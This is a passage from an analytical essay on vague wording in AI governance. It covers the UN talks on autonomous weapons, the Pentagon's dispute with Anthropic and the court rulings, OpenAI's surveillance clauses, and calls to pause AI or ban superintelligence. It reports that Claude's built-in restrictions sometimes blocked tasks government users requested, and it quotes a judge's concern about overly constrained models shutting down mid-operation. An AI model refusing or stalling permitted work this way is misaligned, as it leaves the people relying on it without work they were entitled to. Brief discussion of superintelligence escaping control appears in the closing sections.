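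The chair therefore got agreement partly by making the text vaguer. A drafter accused of vagueness would normally make the text more precise, but precise terms help each delegation see what it would lose, and any delegation can block agreement under the consensus rule.

The characterization also leaves out some worrying cases. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that an earlier rolling text did not cover AI systems that recommend targets to people, such as those Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. An officer who approves each recommendation after a few seconds, with little thought, has still intervened.

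### How much control is meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British non-profit named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. In *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper for the April 2016 meeting, the group started from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. It concluded that some human control is necessary and must be substantial, and it used "meaningful" to name that threshold.

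In a 2018 working paper, the United States told the group that the phrase was too open to interpretation and that differing understandings of "human control" made discussion harder. It preferred the wording of its own 2012 directive, under which commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The working paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. Russia told the group in 2019 that phrases like "meaningful human control" had nothing to do with law and only politicised the talks. It wanted each state to decide how to control its own weapons.

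Article 36 had already replied that critics who focused on the adjective "miss the point". It argued that replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would be just as vague until someone worked out what kind of control the word required. Article 36 said it had offered the phrase as a subject for discussion and negotiation, not as a conclusion.

This seems right as an answer to the American proposal, since "appropriate" has at least as many borderline cases as "meaningful". But the two phrases also differ in their nouns, "judgment" and "control". A commander can use careful judgment before launching a missile that she can't steer or call back, but it is less clear that she has control. A state could therefore object to "control" because it demands more than "judgment", and a perfect definition of "meaningful" would not remove that objection.

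Article 36 also said negotiators should define meaningful human control in terms of predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human judgment with a chance to intervene, and accountability. It argued that, in equally complex surroundings, people have less control over a weapon the larger the area it covers and the longer it runs by itself. Events in a town are harder to predict than those on an empty stretch of sea, and harder to predict over a week than over ten minutes.

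Much of this reached the rolling text. The December 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which put the American noun next to the campaigners'. It then listed ways to achieve this:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out by itself.
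- Make sure the system cannot significantly change its own mission without human intervention.
- Make sure people can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

A military lawyer could use that list to ask an officer how long a drone will fly and over what area, although it gives no numbers and "significantly" and "in time" both have borderline cases. The list is also some evidence for Article 36's view that an open phrase can lead to more specific ones.

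In March 2026 the United States refused to accept "human control" even in this form. It proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026), a campaigner's account of that month's session. A few weeks earlier, the Pentagon had fallen out with the AI company Anthropic, partly over fully autonomous weapons. The American phrase is harder to apply than the one it would have replaced, which suggests that vagueness was not the main American worry. An investigator can find out how long a drone was in the air, but would have to guess whether the officer who launched it acted in good faith.

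Some delegations objected instead that terms like "human control" do not appear in existing international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. Pakistan replied that states should ask whether the safeguards meet the challenges of this century, not whether the terms are already in the law. The objection has some force against a text that only restates existing law, but much less against a new treaty, which is meant to add to that law.

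The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, assessed the draft text shortly before the last session in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It called the draft characterization "workable and principled" and the whole text a strong enough basis to start negotiating. It wanted the group to keep the level of detail on human control. Its complaints were about missing rules. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but a weapon that strikes it later may kill ordinary passengers.

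After the September session, the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that the text no longer included phrases on human control and protection. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch was disappointed that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but thought it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

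### The case for defining first

There are serious reasons to want a definition early, though campaigners for a treaty have long complained that the search for one became an excuse to stall.

Armed forces already depend on autonomy for defence. A warship may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, so its guns can detect, track and fire without waiting for a person to approve each shot. European Security & Defence's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2024) describes some autonomy as accepted and unavoidable for missile interception. A carelessly worded ban could outlaw such defences, and that risk makes navies reluctant to negotiate. Drafters can address this by writing an exception. The 2012 US directive had one for human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, as long as they do not select people as targets. The December 2025 rolling text also left room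 for states to exclude certain types of system later.

A treaty would also be hard to verify. A drone that waits for an order to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check for human control they would need access to code and combat records that armies keep secret. This is probably the hardest practical problem for a treaty, but a better definition would not solve it, because the question of whether a person approved an attack may have a clear answer that outsiders cannot get.

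Together, the two problems raise the fear of unequal compliance. If a treaty requires "meaningful" control, a country with independent courts and a critical press may read that strictly and give up useful weapons, while its rival reads it loosely and gives up nothing. No wording can stop the rival from cheating, but vague wording makes cheating easier to get away with, because the rival can claim to have complied. Commanders, who may face prosecution, also need to know beforehand what the law forbids.

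These are good reasons to insist on precise obligations before a treaty takes effect. They are less clearly reasons to finish the definition before negotiations begin, since states negotiate partly to decide what a treaty will cover.

### When negotiators defined cluster munitions

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions is a test case. A cluster munition is a bomb or shell that scatters many smaller explosives, some of which do not explode at first and kill civilians years later. CCW members discussed these weapons too, but in November 2006 they could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then invited willing governments to a separate process. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 states committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008 that would ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians".

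"Unacceptable harm" is about as vague as "meaningful control", and some governments hoped it would exempt their own more modern cluster munitions. The draft that went to the final conference, in Dublin in May 2008, left one exception to the definition blank, and the negotiators filled it in there. The treaty exempts a weapon if it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and attack a single target, and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself. On 30 May, 107 states adopted the text. They had settled the definition in the last two weeks, about fifteen months after committing to a ban.

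The cluster munitions treaty shows that negotiators can begin before they agree on a definition and still produce an exact one. The precedent is weaker than campaigners might like, for two reasons. Cluster munitions were physical objects with a long record of casualties, and a technician could take one apart and count what was inside, which nobody can do with autonomy. The negotiators had also left the CCW, so no single government could block them, and the United States, Russia and China stayed outside the treaty.

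Unequal compliance was also a real problem. Lithuania left the convention in March 2025 because it wanted every available means of defence against Russia, which had never joined. Vague wording played no part in this, since Lithuania knew exactly what it had given up.

CCW member states, including the major powers, later tried to write a CCW protocol on cluster munitions. The main proposal would have banned those produced before 1980, a cutoff about as clear as a legal line can be. The attempt failed in November 2011, largely because supporters of the Oslo treaty thought the proposal too weak.

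### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

Løvold reports that on 29 October 2026, 163 countries in a committee of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution calling on the CCW to advance to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. A Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had already proposed a mandate to negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with fifteen days of talks a year. Seven countries wanted to finish the draft in 2027.

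The Seventh Review Conference ran in Geneva from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November. Its president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The expert group will elaborate an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will not decide until the drafting is over whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news service Jurist.

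The word "instrument" is usefully ambiguous here because both sides could accept it. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, shows how differently people described the outcome. The Swiss foreign ministry welcomed the mandate to begin drafting as a significant step forward, while campaigners saw the outcome as the lowest common denominator. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

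Disagreement over definitions explains some of the twelve years of talks but not much of this result, which looks much more like plain opposition than confusion about terms. All 128 states had accepted a characterization of the weapons in September, so the talks no longer lacked one in November. Jurist describes the dispute at the conference as being about whether existing law is enough. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, and it also raised procedural objections. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, which would have been a comfortable majority in a forum that voted. Le Poidevin's sources had described the American position as hardening over the previous six months, while the wording was coming together.

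The September agreement may make the text look better than it is, though. States accepted the wording when it wasn't binding, and some might have fought over every clause of a binding treaty. Thöni expects the next two years to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it only regulates. If the instrument starts to look binding, governments will probably reopen the debate over the characterization, and they could easily start with Sari's sensor networks.

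## Anthropic's two restrictions on military use

In early 2026, while diplomats in Geneva were discussing human control over weapons, the US Department of Defense was having a similar argument with Anthropic, one of its suppliers. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for "mass surveillance of Americans" or "lethal autonomous warfare". The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and a senior official complained that the two categories were unclear. By March the department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

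### The official's complaint

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military's terms had always contained the two restrictions, though they were looser than Anthropic's commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. The two restrictions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the military asked the model to do, and could not change the model or shut it down once the military had it.

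In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. In February 2026 a senior official argued that there was "considerable gray area" about what fell into the two categories, as Axios paraphrased it in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*. The official said it was unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them.

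Suppose an analyst wants Claude to search a million intercepted foreign emails, many of them to Americans. She can't tell from the phrase "mass surveillance of Americans" whether the contract allows the search. Asking Anthropic may take days and will mean describing a secret operation to a private company, but going ahead without asking may put the department in breach. An army could reasonably prefer a supplier whose terms don't create this uncertainty.

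The official's own example was weaker. After the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the official said, an Anthropic executive asked the software company Palantir whether Claude had been involved, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations. The district court's order covers what appears to be the same incident, and neither side disputed in that case that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department he had no objection to the use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote in a memo that the use was "clearly permitted under the Terms of Service". Even if the executive did question Claude's involvement, both sides ended up agreeing that the terms allowed it.

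Michael gave another example in a court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the restrictions. That could be a serious burden during a battle, but vagueness isn't the cause, because people ask for an exception when they already know a rule forbids what they want to do.

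On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable", but gave him three days to accept "all lawful uses". Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company.

### Which surveillance counts

Benjamin Wittes, editor in chief of the legal publication Lawfare, supported Anthropic's lawsuit and called the government's action "a gross abuse". But in *The Situation* (Wittes, 2026), he advised the company that its "red lines need some refinement".

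Wittes was less worried about the restriction on weapons, even though governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Amodei had said that fully autonomous weapons "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". Wittes thought the military was not using any such weapons, so this half of the dispute was probably hypothetical. He still wanted to know whether the restriction covered defences against drones and missiles, which shoot at machines but regularly kill people with falling debris. He also pointed out that Amodei objected only to the reliability of current models and had offered to help the military improve them. Like Weizenbaum's limit on tasks that demand wisdom, this restriction could lapse as the technology improved.

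"Mass surveillance" was a bigger problem because the military probably already had uses in mind. The phrase is not a technical term in American surveillance law. Cameras outside the Pentagon that compare every visitor's face with pictures of known terrorists are mass surveillance in a plain sense, but they are legal. Collecting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants would be "wildly illegal". Wittes could not tell which of the legal kinds Anthropic meant to rule out.

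He also asked whether the restriction covered only collecting data or analysing it too. If it covers analysis, it might stop Claude from studying vaccination records, or from working out where Americans live in an area the military is thinking of bombing. It was also unclear whether surveillance had to be covert to count, since governments openly gather a great deal of information about disease and the economy.

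Wittes first looked to existing law for a way to define the restriction. A ban on *unlawful* surveillance would add nothing to what the Pentagon was already offering. Another option was to allow only surveillance of communications that Congress has authorised by statute, which would bar Claude from surveillance based only on a presidential order. The large programme under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which targets foreigners abroad, would still be allowed. Wittes found this option clever but too narrow, because FISA is mostly about communications. A giant DNA database of Americans overseas, for example, would be horribly intrusive but wouldn't violate section 702.

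He ultimately recommended that Anthropic forbid only the covert acquisition of data. In exchange, he would extend the ban beyond communications to any large dataset on Americans that the department obtains secretly, "whether it is doing so legally or not". The ban would apply when there is no warrant or other legal process and the operation is "intended to collect bulk data on some large number of American nationals".

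This is clearer. The analyst with a million emails could go ahead, because somebody has already collected them. It is still unclear how many people make "some large number", and whether the cameras at the Pentagon are acceptable. They operate openly, which should make them acceptable, but Wittes's rule of thumb presumes open collection to be acceptable only when its purpose is something other than intelligence, law enforcement or defence.

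The proposal also changes the restriction's purpose. Anthropic had told the department that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Much of that danger presumably lies in analysis. An agency may hold scattered records on millions of people, too many for any staff to read, and a model could assemble them into a profile of each person. Wittes believed that Anthropic should keep Claude away from spying and leave the government to handle data it had lawfully acquired. His view is defensible, but it is a judgment about which surveillance is dangerous, so his wording would do more than clarify the restriction. By accepting it, Anthropic would have given up the limit on analysis, which may be the more important half.

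### Whether "lawful" is any clearer

"All lawful uses" is a less clear rule than it sounds, because applying it requires knowing what surveillance law permits, and parts of that law are unsettled. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a suspect's location records from a phone company. The ruling did not address whether an agency may buy similar records from a data broker. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* recounts that the Defense Intelligence Agency has bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval.

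Even specialists can get wrong what the law allows. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, said the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to collect or analyse commercially available data at scale. The Intercept pointed to a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the government, including the Defense Department, doing that. The word "lawful" is also hard to apply to weapons. Wittes thought it unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon would pass the military's own legal review.

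The Pentagon's phrase, "all lawful uses", may therefore have about as many borderline cases as Anthropic's restrictions. The department still has a good practical reason to prefer it, because military lawyers have to decide what is lawful anyway, and Anthropic's restrictions would give them a second set of borderline cases, with a private company entitled to argue about the answers. But that doesn't make the phrase clearer to a citizen who wants to know what the military may do with her location data.

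### OpenAI's looser promise

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement respected two of OpenAI's principles, a prohibition on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. Critics doubted his claim. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, the contract at first named only "private information", which would have left the department free to use location or browsing data bought from brokers.

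Altman went back to Michael, and by 2 March they had agreed on two more clauses, though nobody had formally signed them. Under the first, the department may not "intentionally" use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. In the second, the department accepts that this restriction rules out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of such people. The second clause also covers the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

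The table applies each wording to the same four uses.

| Does the wording forbid this? | Anthropic: "mass surveillance of Americans" | Pentagon: "all lawful uses" | OpenAI's March clauses | Wittes's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting Americans' messages in bulk without warrants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secretly buying location records on millions of Americans | Probably | No, in the department's view of the law | Yes, if the tracking is deliberate | Yes |
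| Building profiles of Americans from records that agencies already hold | Unclear | Not if the law allows it | Disputed | No |
| Matching visitors' faces at the Pentagon's entrance | Unclear | No | Unclear | Probably not |

The new clauses addressed the complaint about purchased data but not the broader worry that the department could interpret them loosely enough to evade them. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept that the caveat about intention was a "get out of jail free card". The article cited a 2013 Senate hearing at which the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, denied that the National Security Agency (NSA) collected data on millions of Americans, then added "Not wittingly". Agencies use the term "incidental collection" for information on Americans that they pick up while watching foreigners. They know this will happen but can say that Americans were not the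 target.

"Intentionally" has a legitimate use, because without it the department might breach the contract every time an American's name appeared in a foreign email. A drafter could keep that protection and still close most of the gap, for instance by forbidding surveillance that the department knows will include large numbers of Americans.

Other critics pointed out that the contract clauses OpenAI made public do not define "tracking", "surveillance" or "monitoring". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count it as surveillance if a model built dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.) The ban's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", could also mean either that the ban exists alongside those laws or that it forbids only what they already forbid.

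Outsiders could not resolve any of this because OpenAI had released only excerpts of the contract. Mulligan wrote that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language". Altman also said that the NSA and other intelligence agencies in the department would not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract, but Carson did not believe the contract contained that provision. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, said OpenAI could clarify the matter only by releasing the contract. These critics also made a charge of vagueness, but their objection was that the terms were too vague to be binding.

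OpenAI's clauses also make it harder to believe that unclear wording was the Pentagon's main problem with Anthropic. If the department considers it lawful to buy Americans' data, a clause against using purchased data for tracking restricts a lawful use. The department apparently agreed to such a clause within days of breaking with Anthropic, though its key terms were no better defined than "mass surveillance". The difference may be that OpenAI's version left the department more control. Altman told his staff that Hegseth would have final authority over how the Pentagon used the contract.

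### Two courts, two answers

On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one of the two supply chain designations, along with the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

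Some of Lin's findings bear on the claim that the terms were unworkable, although she did not have to decide what "mass surveillance" means. The restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and praised Claude. Michael and Amodei had spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language. On 4 March, just after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here". Negotiators close to agreeing on a text can't think its subject is impossible to define. But they may have been close because the new draft was clearer than the old terms, so the email doesn't prove the old terms were clear.

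On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington ruled the other way, two to one, on the designation made under a 2018 procurement law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Cir. 2026) that the department had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a risk. Part of that support was a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas military operation. The dispute left the department "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

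On this reasoning, the department did not have to show that Anthropic had misread the contract. It could treat the disagreement itself as evidence of risk and break with Anthropic completely, instead of working out whether the terms allowed each use. This standard is much easier to meet than the one a critic of a proposed law usually faces, since nearly every contract has terms that the parties might one day disagree about. The reasoning is also hard to reconcile with Michael's memo, which described the disputed use as clearly permitted.

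The 2018 law requires the head of an agency to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Defining two phrases more carefully would seem to be such a measure. Lin, applying a similar requirement in the other statute, found nothing in the government's record about which milder measures it had considered.

The majority also worried that Claude itself could behave unpredictably, which more precise contract terms would not prevent. Anthropic trains some restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. (Lin's order describes one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version.) Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, in a passage quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds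 Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the department's action "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). She disagreed with the majority about whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The definition covers the risk that "any person may sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use. It is fair to ask whether a supplier manipulates a product by openly refusing to license some uses of it. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its answer.

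On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

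### A veto by any other wording

Hegseth's public statement on 27 February accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and did not mention grey areas. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, made a more careful version of this argument. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says the institute's brief argued that officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about the conduct of war. The brief added that a supplier who can withhold or put conditions on vital technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

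This objection would apply equally to a perfectly clear restriction. If Anthropic had adopted Wittes's proposal and added a number for "large", the department would still have been unable to use Claude for some lawful operations. Michael complained in his memo of terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", and any worthwhile version of the two restrictions would do that.

Wittes answered that a company may decide what it sells, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy something else. Amodei had offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. This answer is convincing when there are good alternatives, but a supplier's refusal works more like a veto the fewer there are. In February there weren't many, at least for classified work. The official who complained of grey areas also conceded to Axios that other companies' models were "just behind"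 for specialised government uses.

The two objections overlap when a restriction is vague, because somebody then has to interpret it during an operation, and a supplier who does so is taking part in a military decision. If the restriction is exact, the supplier decides only what to agree to before the contract is signed, and a commander can read the contract and plan around it. Clearer definitions would have reduced that part of Hegseth's problem, but they would not have met his demand, which was that Anthropic drop the restrictions rather than define them.

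## Calls to pause AI or prohibit superintelligence

Anthropic's two restrictions were contract terms, so lawyers on both sides had a text to argue about. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, organised two well-known public appeals to stop AI development. These give much less detail, because each makes its main demand in a sentence or two.

The first call came in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. More than 31,000 people signed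 it.

The second was the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. They wanted it to last at least until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama. The number of signatures later passed 134,000.

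The 2023 letter would have stopped the next generation of models at once, while the 2025 statement was about something nobody had yet built.

### What the two texts leave undefined

"More powerful than GPT-4" could refer to the computation used in training, test scores, or the ability to do harm. A small model trained on better data might beat GPT-4 on tests with less computation. OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took, so its competitors could not have applied a limit based on computation exactly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained in April 2023 that the letter was missing "most technical nuance about where we need the pause".

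His objection had merit, but it mattered only for models close to the threshold. A laboratory planning a much larger successor to GPT-4 knew that the signers meant its project. No major laboratory announced a pause in the following six months, and unclear wording is probably a small part of the reason.

A short introduction to the 2025 statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone working together, which is a far higher bar. "Essentially all" also has borderline cases, such as a system that outperforms everyone at science and persuasion but has a poor long-term memory.

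Nobody has the job of deciding when a scientific consensus exists. If four in five AI researchers thought a design was safe but Hinton and Bengio did not, the signers might well disagree about whether that was a consensus. They also didn't say who would enforce the prohibition, or whether "public buy-in" means an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature.

These gaps mostly affect how the prohibition would end. The two conditions for ending it were clearly unmet in 2025 under any definition. The institute's own polling found 64% support for its position and 5% for the status quo, and hardly anyone claims that scientists agree on how to control a superintelligence.

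### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, was among the statement's most careful critics. He debated it with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, in *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ball called both a ban and superintelligence "quite nebulous" ideas and said that any law would have to define superintelligence. He also worried that a ban could be too broad, which is a separate problem from vagueness. He asked listeners to imagine a system that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up many sciences, and surpassed every person at coding and legal reasoning. He expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it had to be dangerous, but a law against superintelligence might forbid it.

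His other argument is about the statement's exit clause. Scientists can't agree that superintelligence is safe unless somebody studies it, and Ball thought this would require building at least large parts of it. Under a prohibition, only a specially authorised group could do that work, and he considered the resulting monopoly, "perhaps a global governmental cartel of some kind", a danger in itself.

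The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball would have stayed silent if the signers had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. That surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he had assumed the "until proven safe" condition was there to win over people like Ball. Ball's position makes sense because a permanent ban, though stricter, doesn't require an authorised laboratory or anyone to judge whether there is a consensus.

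Ball's strongest point is that the drawbacks of a prohibition depend on details the statement leaves out. One signer may imagine a safety test before release, while another imagines a world authority that inspects data centres, and both can sign the same sentence. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, went further than Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. That was a poor reading, since the introduction praises AI tools and the demand covers only superintelligence.

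### A statement is not a statute

The blogger Scott Alexander answered that people can reasonably declare a shared aim before working out specific plans, so that everyone learns how widely others hold it. He also asked why the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Kokotajlo agreed that the statement was "not an actual detailed policy proposal". Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

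Ball replied that child labour is far easier to restrict. He was right, since an inspector can see a child working at a machine. This means a ban on superintelligence would be hard to carry out, but it doesn't mean supporters should have defined the terms before calling for one. American campaigners for an assault weapons ban also used a slogan, and the 1994 law then defined what was banned, including magazines that hold more than ten rounds.

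In the debate, Tegmark also argued that a law need not define superintelligence. Under his proposal, developers would have to persuade independent experts that a powerful system would not help terrorists make biological weapons and that people could keep it under control. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years before it can start building. He expected that nobody could yet make such a case for superintelligence, so the rule would in practice prohibit it.

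Ball said this was a licensing system rather than a ban. He said aviation regulators don't ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. They check specific claims, such as that the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, and he doubted that anyone could write such claims for a general-purpose AI. Ball thought that if Tegmark's side could turn its fears into tests with an agreed pass mark, the laboratories would probably run them without a law. He also expected political pressure to make the regulator refuse models that threaten jobs.

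Unlike the statement, Tegmark's proposal specifies who would decide. But it still leaves "under control" undefined, and it would require approval for many systems well short of superintelligence. Some signatories of the statement might not want that, so Ball was right that the next stage involves more than filling in technicalities.

Some people who favour a ban also make the charge of vagueness. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* criticises proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI of roughly human ability) that define AGI as whatever might lead to human extinction. A regulator has to act before the harm occurs, and such a definition gives it nothing to measure. The paper argues that courts can tolerate some ambiguity in ordinary crimes because a mistake there doesn't end civilisation. It recommends setting exact limits on earlier, less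 dangerous steps, as nuclear treaties do.

### A halt with numbers in it

Several groups tried to supply the missing detail. The institute published policy recommendations three weeks after its 2023 letter, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) followed that November. The most detailed attempt came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes the October statement and describes how such a prohibition could work. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which has four main numerical limits.

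| Limit | Number | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No training above | 10^24 operations | DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 |
| No further training of existing models above | 10^23 operations | A tenth of the main cap |
| No training without approval above | 10^22 operations | About a week's work for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips |
| No unmonitored group of chips larger than | 16 H100s or the equivalent | About $500,000 in 2025 |

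The limits support one another. At the rate in the table, an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips would need about 100 weeks to reach the main cap, so anyone using one to cheat would make slow progress. Governments would have 120 days to move larger clusters into declared facilities, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. American and Chinese inspectors would each have to approve any training run above 10^22 operations.

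The draft defines superintelligence as an AI so capable that it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not test for that, but they would not need to, because another clause provides that anyone who trains a model without authorisation and in breach of the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Enforcement therefore depends on the numerical limits, and the vague definition only explains why they exist.

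Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They defend numerical caps as a way to avoid disputes over "differing interpretations of qualitative language". As precedent, they cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They call their figures guesses that need further study. They also concede that their definition of AI is "possibly too broad" and needs work to clearly exclude spellcheckers. They kept it broad because a narrow definition might encourage researchers to pursue superintelligence by a method it didn't mention.

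A cap on computation is not enough, because developers keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the cap would achieve what today takes 81 times as much computation. The agreement therefore also restricts research, again in vague terms. It covers work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed.

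A researcher with an idea for a slightly better training method can't tell from those words whether she may pursue it. She could ask the agreement's technical body, which would sort restricted research into controlled and prohibited kinds and answer questions about the boundary. It would also keep a list of approved techniques for the larger training runs. Hart described a very similar arrangement for workplace safety. But the stakes for her are high, since governments would have to punish prohibited work and the ban extends to teaching and publishing it.

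The draft also leaves the exit conditions open. These could include a safety field with years of success and "an established consensus" about its methods, so someone would still have to decide when scientists agree.

### From "too vague" to "too strict"

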